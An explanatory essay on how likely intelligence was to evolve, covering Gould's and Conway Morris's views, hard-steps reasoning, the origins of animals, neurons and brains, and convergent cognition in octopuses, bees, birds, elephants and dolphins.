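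Sea anemones, which belong to the same branch as jellyfish, also have Hox genes. In one species, *Nematostella*, these genes are active in staggered zones whose edges match the walls that divide the animal's gut. *Analysis of SMAD1/5 target genes in a sea anemone* reports that silencing individual Hox genes stopped the matching pairs of walls from forming. *Nematostella* also shares the Wnt signalling system with bilaterians. According to *Highly conserved and extremely evolvable*, strong Wnt signals at the anemone's mouth end activate genes that mark the rear of a bilaterian, and weak signals at the other end activate genes that mark the front.

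Much of this toolkit therefore existed before the jellyfish branch split from ours, at least 20 million years before the Cambrian. It can't have set off the Cambrian explosion by itself, but it made later evolution much easier, since a small change in where a gene is active can move or repeat a whole structure. The toolkit is also the kind of shared inheritance that the Lucky Ancestor hypothesis describes.

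### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for luck in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of soft-bodied animals from the middle Cambrian. In a passage that *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes, he imagines rewinding the tape of life to the Burgess seas, erasing everything that happened afterwards and playing it again. If every replay resembled the original, the actual history more or less had to happen.

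Gould expected the replays to differ. Many Burgess body plans died out, and he saw no sign that the survivors were better built than the rest. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* explains that he therefore compared mass extinctions to lotteries. *Pikaia*, a small Burgess animal related to vertebrates, happened to survive. Without it there might have been no fish or people. Gould doubted that, even after a million replays, "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, which quotes the remark, separates two ideas in his notion of contingency. One is that chance events are unpredictable. The other is that later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early accident can permanently close off a path.

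Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist of the Burgess Shale, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence in his reply, *The Crucible of Creation* (1998). He argued that living things face a limited number of problems, which have a limited number of engineering solutions, and that evolution keeps arriving at them. His evidence is the abundance of convergent evolution. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* reports his comparison of evolution to a drop of water, which runs downhill along the easiest path and always ends up in the sea. He thinks a replay of evolution would again bring a species like ours to prominence. Foote, in *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of the book, asked how anyone could tell the inevitable features of life's history from the accidental ones.

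Gould and Conway Morris disagree partly because they describe outcomes at different levels of detail. Gould is most convincing about particular lineages, and Conway Morris about functions such as vision or flight. A world without vertebrates could still have fast swimmers with good eyes. The length of the replay also matters, because lineages that reach the same nearby solution in a short time may reach different ones over a longer time.

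Recent fossil evidence gives reasons both to doubt and to accept that chance played a large role. If the vertebrates' branch already existed in the Ediacaran, its future may not have depended on one Burgess species. But *Sea level controls on Ediacaran-Cambrian animal radiations* finds that two earlier communities of Ediacaran organisms had largely disappeared by about 550 million years ago, so there may have been a lottery before the one Gould described.

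Gould's replay of the tape of life, though, starts too late to show how likely the animal body plan was to evolve. Many of the Burgess animals already had nerves, muscles and guts, so a replay from that point would test only which of them survive.

### Many eyes, one body plan

Conway Morris's evidence has the same limitation, as the biologist Nick Longrich points out in The Conversation. Eyes evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses, worms and jellyfish. Jaws evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses and worms, and legs in arthropods, octopuses and four kinds of fish. But all of these are eumetazoans, animals with a symmetrical body, a mouth, a gut, muscles and a nervous system. As far as we know, that body evolved once, though whether neurons also evolved only once is a separate dispute. The repeated evolution of eyes therefore shows that eyes evolve easily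 in animals with this kind of body, but it is hardly evidence about how easily the body itself evolved.

Longrich then infers that an innovation that happened only once was improbable. He lists seven that humans needed and that he believes happened only once: life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, bony skeletons and human intelligence. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of all seven would be one in 10 million, and at 1% each it would be one in 100 trillion. The multiplication is sound as long as each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. But Longrich chose the figures for illustration, and the result depends on them. At 90% per step, almost half of all habitable planets would produce intelligence.

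A better test is how many other lineages had the opportunity to evolve the trait and failed. One failure is weak evidence that the trait is hard to evolve, but ten would be much stronger evidence. If each lineage had a 50% chance of evolving it, the chance that all ten would miss it is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Longrich's inference is therefore strong if many other lineages had a fair chance of becoming animals and none did. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, review three reasons why that condition might not hold.

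### Does a single origin mean long odds?

Other lineages may have evolved the trait and then died out, as the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006. He found that innovations that seem to have happened only once are much more likely to be older than the Cambrian than innovations that happened repeatedly, as we would expect if evidence of other origins is lost over time. He also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some predatory snails use on their prey. Between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out. But the difference in dates has another possible explanation, which is that an innovation that all later complexity depends on has to be old, however easy it was to evolve.

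The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how the evidence could disappear. Plants and algae photosynthesise with plastids, structures in their cells that descend from bacteria. An ancestor of plants and many algae took in such a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. They then recognised that the ancestors of *Paulinella* had done something very similar, with a different lineage of bacteria, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Some of the genes from that bacterium are now in the amoeba's own nucleus, and the cell sends the proteins they code for into the structures that descend from the bacterium. Importing proteins this way is a hallmark of a true organelle, so some researchers count these structures as plastids at an early stage of evolution.

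Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, whereas the older acquisition of photosynthesis led to more than 500,000 species of land plants alone. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out before the Cambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised a second acquisition from any fossils it left.

A loss rate that high would invalidate the calculation about ten lineages. Suppose only 1% of successes leave evidence we can recognise today. Ten lineages, each with a 50% chance of success, would then leave no sign of a second origin about 95% of the time, so the lack of one would be almost no evidence about how likely success is. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that a trait built by many genes is unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants. That may be true of a lineage that loses a trait and survives,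 but an extinct lineage has no descendants in which to find traces.

*Paulinella* is a limited example of easy evolution, because the amoeba already had a complex cell and the bacterium could already photosynthesise. Its history shows that complex cells can acquire photosynthetic bacteria more than once, but not how hard it was for complex cells or photosynthesis to evolve.

Another possibility is that the first success prevents later ones. Bacteria evolved ways to get energy from light at least twice, once with retinal-based pigments and once with chlorophyll. Modelling by Burnetti and Ratcliff, described by Mills and colleagues, suggests why both groups persist. One system makes better use of the available light and the other makes better use of the protein needed to build it, so neither can take over the whole range of conditions. But each prevents a newcomer of its own type from becoming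 established. Early animals might have done the same by filling the available ways of life before any rival got started. How well an early group can block rivals depends on the ecology, and Booth and Doolittle called a similar account of the first complex cells "ecologically naive".

A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and it could no longer begin the same way once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air. The case is weaker for animals. Their burrowing brought oxygen into the seafloor mud, but it isn't obvious why that would stop a second kind of animal from evolving.

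These explanations weaken the inference that animals were unlikely to evolve because they evolved only once, but they don't show that animals were likely to evolve. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative. The case of *Paulinella* is persuasive because biologists found a living second example, and nobody has found an equivalent for animals.

### Cells that swallow

Whether the animal body plan evolved only once depends on how we define it. If it means a large body with many kinds of cell working together, at least four other living lineages have something comparable, including land plants, kelp and mushroom-forming fungi. Complex multicellularity has therefore evolved independently at least five times, which suggests it is fairly easy to evolve for lineages that already have complex cells.

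Animal cells can swallow other cells, a process called phagocytosis. Animals use it to feed, fight infection and shape the body as it develops. Plants and fungi have lost this ability because a rigid wall surrounds each of their cells. If the trait is defined as a complex body made of cells capable of phagocytosis, animals are the only known case.

Almost anything is unique if described narrowly enough, so a narrow description needs a justification. Two features of animals provide a reasonable one. An animal that lives by eating other organisms benefits from finding and catching them, which makes muscles and nerves worth maintaining. Its soft cells can also change shape and move, which walled cells mostly can't. The other complex lineages are large, ancient and successful, so they are good evidence that big bodies evolve easily. But none of them has evolved a brain, which makes them weak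 evidence that brains evolve easily.

Mills and colleagues consider it unclear why swallowing cells formed complex bodies only once. Combining such cells with a complex body may be intrinsically difficult. Animals may also have filled their niches faster than plants or fungi filled theirs, or other animal-like lineages may have existed and died out.

### Was oxygen the trigger?

Some researchers think that animals evolved when they did because oxygen had become available. The air held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Geobiologists estimate from the physiology of living animals that the first animals needed about 0.1% to 1% of today's level. Everyone agrees that animals need some oxygen, but researchers disagree about whether a rise in oxygen determined when they evolved.

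Carlisle and colleagues date the origin of animals to about the time when the oceans were gaining oxygen. Some estimates also put the oxygen level before then close to or below the minimum animals need, but others put it above that minimum hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. If Lole Durbin and colleagues are right that animals are 700 to 800 million years old, an Ediacaran rise in oxygen came too late to explain their origin, though it could still have helped them diversify. Even that is uncertain, because *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition* presents evidence from Siberia that a widespread lack of oxygen in the oceans continued while animals were diversifying.

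Experiments with snowflake yeast suggest that a little oxygen might even be worse than none. Snowflake yeast is baker's yeast whose cells stay attached after they divide, so that they form branching clusters. Researchers let the clusters evolve at three oxygen levels, as Mills and colleagues report:

| Oxygen, as a share of today's level | What happened to cluster size |
|---|---|
| 0% | Clusters of yeast that cannot use oxygen grew significantly larger |
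| 27% | Clusters stayed closer to their original size, especially in yeast that depends on oxygen |
| 72% | Clusters of yeast that depends on oxygen grew significantly larger |

A likely reason is that oxygen has to seep into a cluster from the outside. When oxygen is scarce, the inner cells of a large cluster get very little, so small clusters do better. If the same was true of the first animals, low oxygen may have kept them small or delayed their evolution for a long time.

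The comparison is loose. Even the middle oxygen level, 27%, is well above most estimates for the oceans before the Ediacaran. The single-celled ancestors of animals could probably live with or without oxygen. Unlike yeast, they probably also had flagella, whip-like hairs that could have driven oxygenated water through a colony. The experiment shows that simple clusters can evolve to be larger under some conditions, but yeast began with a complex cell and has cell walls, so we can learn little from it about the step that sets animals apart.

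Oxygen also doesn't easily explain why animals evolved only once. When an outside barrier lifts, biologists generally expect several lineages that were ready for the change to make it independently at about the same time. Anyone who gives oxygen the main role must therefore also assume that the first animals shut out their rivals or that the rivals died out. A rare genetic or cellular change would explain the single origin more directly, but it would leave the timing to chance.

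## How many times have neurons, brains and complex cognition evolved?

All animals share a common ancestor, but biologists disagree about whether their neurons evolved only once. Brains may have evolved once or several times, depending partly on what counts as a brain. Complex cognition has evolved several times, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as we know. These counts are evidence about how easily evolution finds intelligence because our existence guarantees that we observe our own origin, but not a second one.

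### Did comb jellies evolve their own neurons?

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are transparent sea predators that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They look like jellyfish but belong to a separate branch of the animal family tree. One species, *Pleurobrachia bachei*, has about 10,000 to 15,000 neurons (Moroz and Romanova, 2022, *Alternative neural systems*). The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz has argued since 2012 that comb jellies evolved their neurons independently of all other animals.

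His main evidence is genetic. If every neuron descends from one ancestral type, neurons everywhere should share some genes that other cells don't use. Moroz and Kohn (2016), in *Independent origins of neurons and synapses*, conclude that no such set of genes exists. Comb jellies lack some of the genes that build neurons in other animals, and they have others, such as *ELAV*, that are not active in their neurons. They also have neurexin, one of a pair of proteins that help to hold synapses together in vertebrates, but not its partner, neuroligin. (A synapse is a junction where a neuron passes a signal to another cell.)

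The chemical signals differ too. Serotonin, dopamine, histamine and acetylcholine carry signals between neurons in bilaterians, but Moroz and Romanova report that these chemicals don't do so in comb jellies. Comb jellies seem to rely largely on peptides (short chains of amino acids), and nobody has found related peptides in any other major group.

The difference in transmitters is weaker evidence than it appears, because jellyfish and other cnidarians don't use those chemicals as transmitters either, according to Moroz and Romanova. Yet most biologists think that cnidarian neurons and ours have a common origin, and *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* describes their molecular machinery as remarkably similar. If neurons with one origin can use such different transmitters, the unusual transmitters of comb jellies don't require a second origin. Moroz and Romanova instead suggest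 in *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* (2023) that neurons might have evolved three times, in comb jellies, cnidarians and bilaterians.

The structure of the comb jelly's nerve net provides more evidence. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal have held that nervous systems consist of separate cells. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a comb jelly's net in three dimensions and found that its neurons share one continuous outer membrane. A signal can therefore travel from one cell body to another without crossing a synapse.

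*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* considers the fusion of comb jelly neurons more likely to be a later specialisation than an ancient trait, since some cnidarians and bilaterians also have fused neurons. It still supports separate origins for comb jelly neurons on other grounds. Connections between neurons also vary within cnidarians. *Revisiting nerve nets* reports that researchers found no synapses among 20 interconnected neurons in the inner nerve net of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. Those neurons probably communicate through channels that let electrical current pass directly between cells.

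The dispute is partly about the word "neuron". Moroz and Romanova define neurons by what they do, as cells that release chemicals at synapses, control behaviour and can take part in learning. On this definition, neurons can have several origins, as wings can. They quote a discussion from about 60 years ago in which the zoologist G. A. Horridge described some signal-carrying cells in comb jellies as nerve cells that had originated independently. He added that any such definition becomes arbitrary for the simplest cases, just as no particular number of stones makes a heap.

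### Did comb jellies or sponges branch off first?

Sponges have no neurons or muscles, so for more than a century most zoologists placed them on the first branch of the animal tree, with neurons appearing later. In 2008 the biologist Casey Dunn and his colleagues compared genes from 77 species and found comb jellies on the first branch instead. Dozens of studies have since supported one side or the other. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains why the question is hard to settle. The first two splits may have been less than five million years apart, so few distinctive mutations had time to accumulate, and about 600 million years of later change have obscured them.

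*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by looking at which genes sit together on the same chromosome. Two chromosomes occasionally fuse, and later rearrangements mix their genes. Further rearrangements are very unlikely to separate the two sets of genes again, just as more shuffling is very unlikely to separate two packs of cards that have been shuffled together. A mixed chromosome that several groups share is therefore good evidence that they inherited it from the same ancestor.

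Schultz and his colleagues compared animals with three kinds of single-celled relatives. They found seven cases in which two sets of genes are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in at least one single-celled relative, but on the same chromosome in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. In four of the seven, the two sets had also mixed. The simplest explanation is that the chromosomes fused after comb jellies had branched off. No case supported sponges as the first branch.

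Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, objects to the method the team used to rule out coincidence. They shuffled the genes of each species separately and counted how often groups as large as the real ones appeared. But sponge and jellyfish chromosomes resemble each other because the animals are related, so shuffling them independently underestimates how often shared groups arise by chance. When Copley corrected for this, only three of the seven fusions kept their statistical support. Two of those three are the only ones that appear in comparisons with more than one single-celled relative. In both, the genes have barely mixed in the sponge, so the argument from irreversible mixing doesn't apply to them.

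His criticism weakens the case for comb jellies but does not support the case for sponges. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes* compares which genes each animal has and favours sponges with a probability of 0.99. However, this probability depends on the model of evolution used, and opposing studies have also reported near-certainty.

Steenwyk and King (2025) made the most ambitious recent case for sponges in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, running 785 tests on new and published data. Dunn and several colleagues then found mistakes in the analysis. An imbalance between the numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and the software had mishandled another step. *Science* retracted the paper at Steenwyk and King's request on 5 February 2026, within three months of publication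 (Thorp, 2026, *Retraction of Research Article*). According to Dunn, the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

The evidence currently favours comb jellies, but not strongly enough to settle the question. Even if it were settled, we still would not know how many times neurons evolved. The table shows how many changes each history requires, assuming that placozoans, which lack neurons like sponges do, are more closely related to us than sponges and comb jellies are.

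| First branch | If neurons evolved once | If comb jellies evolved them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Comb jellies | 1 origin, 2 losses (sponges and placozoans) | 2 origins, no losses |
| Sponges | 1 origin, 1 loss (placozoans) | 2 origins, no losses |

A single origin of neurons requires one more change than separate origins if comb jellies branched first, and the same number if sponges did. But this count treats gains and losses as equally likely, and complex organs are usually much easier to lose than to gain. Moroz and Kohn reply that no animal lineage, apart from parasites, is known to have lost its nervous system. This is a reasonable argument against a double loss, but whether sponges and placozoans ever had neurons is the point in dispute, so we can't use them as examples of animals that never did.

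If Moroz is right, four early animal branches began without neurons. Comb jellies and the shared branch of cnidarians and bilaterians evolved them independently, while sponges and placozoans did not. Four cases are too few to estimate the probability precisely, but two origins among them would make it very unlikely that neurons were a one-in-a-million accident for an early animal. If Moroz is wrong, we know of only one origin of neurons and have little idea how likely it was.

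### One brain or many?

Comb jellies also have a possible brain, the aboral organ, which sits at the end of the body opposite the mouth and senses gravity, light and pressure. ScienceAlert's *The Comb Jelly 'Brain' Is Far More Complex Than We Ever Realized* describes a 2026 study that reconstructed the organ in three dimensions and found about 900 cells of 17 types, 11 of them new to science. The fused nerve net forms synapses with cells in the organ, and many of the organ's cells also seem to release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue.

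Pawel Burkhardt, who led the study, concluded that "evolution seems to have invented centralized nervous systems more than once" (SciTechDaily, *This 550-Million-Year-Old Creature May Already Have Had a Brain*). Developmental genes that comb jellies share with other animals are active in different patterns in the aboral organ, which makes a separate origin plausible. But the team doesn't yet know how far the organ controls behaviour, and most of the newly described cells are secretory or ciliated, so the organ isn't yet a second example of a complex nervous system.

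Biologists disagree about whether the brains of insects, octopuses and vertebrates, which are all bilaterians, descend from one ancestral brain. Many groups with brains have close relatives without them, so either brains evolved repeatedly or some lineages lost them. In *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains*, Schuster and Hirth (2023) studied this question using regulatory DNA, which doesn't code for proteins but controls when and where nearby genes are active.

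Schuster and Hirth took three regulatory sequences that help build corresponding midbrain circuits in flies and vertebrates, and searched 31 animal genomes for similar sequences near the same genes. To count as a match, a sequence had to be at least 60% identical over at least 55 letters of DNA. No sponge, comb jelly or cnidarian had all three. The full set appeared only in bilaterians with brains, including a segmented worm, a flatworm and the lancelet, a small relative of vertebrates. Schuster and Hirth infer that the common ancestor of these animals already had the genetic controls for building midbrain circuits.

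The match between sequences and brains is imperfect. The octopus, which has the most impressive brain of any invertebrate, lacks one of the three sequences, and so does a rotifer, a microscopic animal with a simple brain. The sea urchin has two of the three even though adults have no brain. The acorn worm does fit a link with brains, since its nervous system is mostly a net with some nerve cords and it has none of the sequences. A lineage can apparently lose a sequence and keep its brain, so the octopus doesn't refute a single origin. Still, the sequences are better evidence about the ancestor's genetic controls than about its anatomy.

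Evolution often reuses old genetic controls for new purposes. The same genes can mark positions along the body whether or not a brain later develops there. Moroz and Romanova warn against assuming that structures come from the same ancestral organ just because the same genes help to build them. The gene *Pax6*, for example, helps to build eyes that evolved separately. Schuster and Hirth chose sequences with a specific role in brain circuits to avoid this problem, but finding that role in flies and vertebrates today doesn't prove that the sequences had it more than 540 million years ago.

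Evidence from nerve cords favours repeated evolution. In vertebrates, flies and one much-studied segmented worm, similar genes are active in a similar order from the midline of the developing main nerve cord outwards. Many biologists took this as a sign that these animals had inherited the cord from a common ancestor. Martín-Durán and colleagues (2018), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, examined the same genes in a wider range of animals, including rotifers, ribbon worms, brachiopods and a second segmented worm, *Owenia*. None showed the full pattern, not even *Owenia*, whose nerve cord resembles those of flies and vertebrates. Since a cord can develop without the pattern, the pattern is poor evidence of a single ancestral cord, and the team concluded that similar cords had evolved independently.

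A brain and a nerve cord are different structures, so both results can be right. The ancestor of most bilaterians may have had a small cluster of neurons at the front and a loose net or several thin cords behind it. Different lineages could then have evolved thicker cords independently.

The three-banded panther worm, *Hofstenia miamia*, might preserve something like an early stage of brain evolution. It has a concentration of nerve tissue at the front, but Schuster and Hirth found only one of their three regulatory sequences in it. According to a preprint covered in The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026), the structure of this brain is unique, which hints that nerve tissue became centralised before it divided into distinct regions. However, biologists disagree about where the worm belongs on the evolutionary tree. It may come from an early branch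 of the bilaterians, or it may be a relative of starfish and acorn worms that has become simpler, in which case we may learn little from its brain about the original one.

If the wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses had a small cluster of neurons at its front end, brains would have a single origin. Either way, vertebrates and molluscs evolved large brains separately, and arthropods such as insects evolved complex brains of their own.

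### How octopuses and bees solve problems

Complex cognition here means behaviour such as making tools, waiting for a better reward, learning a new skill from another animal or combining different kinds of information. Octopuses and their relatives are the animals most distantly related to us that do several of these things well. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024), an octopus has about 500 million neurons, almost ten times as many as a mouse brain. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

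In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. Untrained octopuses watched four demonstrations from a neighbouring tank and were then offered both balls. They consistently chose the same colour as their demonstrator, and learned faster by watching than the demonstrators had through training. Critics pointed out that watching may simply have drawn their attention to one ball, which would require less understanding than imitation.

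Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, can also wait for better food. In a 2021 experiment, Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues let six cuttlefish choose between a piece of prawn available immediately and a live shrimp, which they preferred, behind a door that opened later. The longest each cuttlefish would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp was visible but its door never opened, they took the prawn without waiting long, so the sight of a shrimp alone doesn't explain the longer waits.

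Insects manage some surprising tasks with much smaller brains. A bee has about a million neurons. In 2017 Olli Loukola and his colleagues tested whether bumblebees could learn to move a ball to a target for sugar water. Bees succeeded in 99% of trials after watching another bee do it, 78% after seeing a hidden magnet move the ball, and 34% with no demonstration. Some observers used a ball that was closer to the target than the one they had seen moved, so they were not just copying the demonstrator's movements.

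Alice Bridges and her colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a harder puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. No bee in the untrained colonies solved it in up to 24 days with the boxes. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by temporarily rewarding the first step, and 5 of the 15 bees that watched them learned to open the box.

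These experiments show that bees can learn flexibly, but not that they have anything like general intelligence. The researchers chose a task within a bee's abilities and measured success only at that task. Whether insects count as having complex cognition depends on how varied we require an animal's abilities to be, and insects are nearer the simple end of that range than octopuses are.

### How birds, elephants and dolphins solve problems

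In 2002 Alex Weir and his colleagues gave two New Caledonian crows a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. The birds needed a hooked wire to lift it. When one crow took the only hook, the other, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a new one. The researchers then gave her only straight wire, and she made a hook and got the food in nine of ten valid trials. Researchers later found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows also bend natural plant stems, so Betty may have applied a habit of her species rather than invented a solution through insight into an unfamiliar material, as it had seemed.

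Kea, parrots from New Zealand, have done well in a test closer to general reasoning. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) taught six kea that they could exchange black tokens, but not orange ones, for food. An experimenter then drew a token from each of two jars, keeping both tokens hidden, and the birds tended to choose the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens. They also took into account a barrier that kept part of a jar out of reach and an experimenter's preference for black tokens. Combining numbers with physical and social information is a better sign of general ability than a single trick, though six birds is a small sample.

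Elephants seem to understand that cooperation requires a partner who is able to help, not just one who is nearby. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and his colleagues tested 12 elephants in pairs, using a single rope threaded around a table that held food. If both elephants pulled their ends together, the table slid towards them, but if only one pulled, the rope slipped out. When the researchers released one elephant before the other, the first to arrive learned to wait up to 45 seconds for its partner. Elephants often stopped trying when their partner couldn't reach the rope.

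Dolphins have passed a comparable test. In 2018 Kelly Jaakkola and her colleagues trained pairs of dolphins to press separate underwater buttons within one second of each other. When the trainers sent one dolphin up to 20 seconds before the other, the first waited and the pair still succeeded. Lancaster notes that dolphins can also recognise themselves in a mirror.

Chimpanzees and other apes, our closest relatives, do many of these things too. The common ancestors humans share with dolphins, elephants, crows and octopuses probably did few of them. Most descendants of the last common ancestor of humans and elephants have small brains and much less flexible behaviour. The simplest explanation is that complex cognition evolved separately in primates, elephants, toothed whales, crows, parrots and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish). That makes at least six origins,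 or five if crows and parrots inherited much of their ability from a shared ancestor.

### What birds and mammals inherited

One part of a brain can evolve separately in different groups of animals even if they inherited another part from a common ancestor. All vertebrate brains have a forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain, and the upper part of the forebrain is the pallium. In mammals, most of the pallium is the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. In birds, the neurons of the pallium are mostly in clusters instead. According to Lancaster, these neurons are more densely packed in some crows and parrots than in primates.

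Three studies in *Science* in 2025 compared these forebrains cell by cell. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked where and when neurons form in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. Birds and mammals both have circuits that carry sensory information through a series of stations in the pallium, but the neurons at matching stations form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain. The researchers concluded that the more advanced sensory processing evolved separately in birds and mammals.

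In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba and colleagues recorded which genes are active in individual cells. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons. They also share excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium have changed much more.

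In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the regulatory DNA of each cell type. They also found that inhibitory neurons are very similar in birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons vary in how similar they are between the two groups, and the closest match is between those in one region of the bird pallium and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

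Birds and mammals therefore inherited the basic layout of the brain, most inhibitory neurons and an early form of the hippocampus. The arrangement of the pallium, many excitatory neurons and the advanced sensory circuits evolved further in each lineage. Crows are good evidence that intelligence does not need a six-layered cortex, but much weaker evidence that it evolves easily in animals without a vertebrate brain. To assess that second claim, we need to look at the octopus.

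The brains of elephants and whales evolved even less independently of ours, because all three groups also share a neocortex inherited from a common ancestor. These animals show that large brains and flexible behaviour can evolve repeatedly from a small-brained mammal.

### Human-level intelligence is known once

No other living species has language with nested clauses, technology that accumulates over generations, or science. Humans differ less from other great apes in brain anatomy than in achievements. According to Lancaster, humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, or roughly 8 billion more. Human neurons also have longer and more branched extensions, and the cortex has an estimated 14 trillion more synapses. But the human cortex has the same layers, and researchers have not confirmed any type of neuron unique to humans.

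If more of the same neurons were enough for human intelligence, the last step, from a suitable ape to a human, would have been relatively easy for evolution. Lancaster considers it unclear how much of human intelligence comes from quantity and how much from new features. Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation, because African elephants have 257 billion neurons to our 86 billion. But nearly all of theirs are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that is important for controlling movement, and their cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

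At least five other lineages have evolved complex cognition, and none has reached our level. This makes it unlikely that each had a very high chance of doing so by now, but it hardly distinguishes a moderate chance from a minute one. If each of five lineages had a 50% chance, the probability that all five would fail is only about 3%. At a 10% chance it is 59%, and at one in a billion it is practically 100%.

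Humans may also have prevented other species from succeeding, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. The strongest case is the other hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, controlled fire and made sophisticated tools. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through their territory. Competition with our species may have caused their disappearance, although small populations and a changing climate may also have contributed. Neanderthals also interbred with our ancestors, so our species partly absorbed them.

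Neanderthals do not count as an independent origin, because they shared an ancestor with us less than a million years ago that already had a large brain and stone tools. At most, they show that more than one population descended from that ancestor could evolve cognition close to our level.

Pre-emption explains less about distant lineages. Modern humans have existed for 300,000 years and have dominated most habitats for a much shorter time, whereas relatives of today's dolphins already had large brains about 15 million years ago. For most of the history of dolphins, crows and octopuses, there were no humans to stop them from becoming more intelligent. Perhaps these animals didn't do so because they lacked hands, long childhoods, or a way of life that rewarded further intelligence.

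Pre-emption also limits what we can learn from the lack of an earlier civilisation on Earth. That lack is evidence that civilisation is hard to evolve only to the extent that an earlier one could have arisen and disappeared without preventing ours.

### Brains that may not scale

One of Shulman and Bostrom's two caveats about the evidence from repeated evolution is that the brains of other clever animals might not scale to human level. The octopus brain, for example, may have a design that works well with 500 million neurons but can't usefully grow to 100 billion. Its success would then show that moderately intelligent brains are easy for evolution to find, but not whether scalable ones are.

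The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that rodent species with more neurons also tend to have larger neurons, so brain mass rises much faster than neuron count. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. She estimates that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primates evolved a more compact way to add neurons, without which the human brain might not have been possible.

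Birds also pack neurons densely, and they evolved this trait separately from primates. This makes it less likely that compact brains depend on a unique accident, though no bird has come close to the human total of neurons. That caveat about scale is most serious for insects and comb jellies, whose nervous systems are furthest from human scale. Comb jellies may have evolved neurons independently, but their lineage has not produced a large brain in more than 500 million years. A second origin of neurons might therefore have produced a kind that does not lead to anything close to general intelligence.

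### Luck in the shared ancestor

The other caveat is the Lucky Ancestor hypothesis, that separate lineages succeeded because they all inherited the same rare advantage. The more recent their common ancestor, the more of their success could be due to this kind of luck. Crows and humans both inherited a vertebrate brain, so we can't use their intelligence to estimate how unlikely that brain was to evolve. Octopuses and humans share much less, but they still share neurons, synapses and a large set of developmental genes.

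Those genes surprised biologists. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it futile to search for corresponding genes except in very close relatives (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025, *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*). Researchers later found related genes directing the growth of eyes and limbs in both insects and vertebrates. Sharing these genes makes similar results easier to evolve, so two lineages that use them are not fully independent trials. But the genes don't determine the result, since animals as different as crabs and moles build their bodies with much the same ones.

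The comb jelly dispute bears on whether complex nervous systems depended on a lucky event. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, the ancestor they shared with other animals had none, and the origin of neurons can't have been that event. But it could still have been something older. Comb jellies and other animals both have genes for releasing packets of chemicals from cells, a process that existed before neurons and that synapses depend on. They also share signals that organise the embryo. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Repeated a Nobel Prize-Winning Experiment* describes how biologists moved a speck of tissue from a comb jelly embryo into a sea anemone embryo, and the anemone began to form a second body axis. The signals still work between the two lineages, which separated about 700 million years ago.

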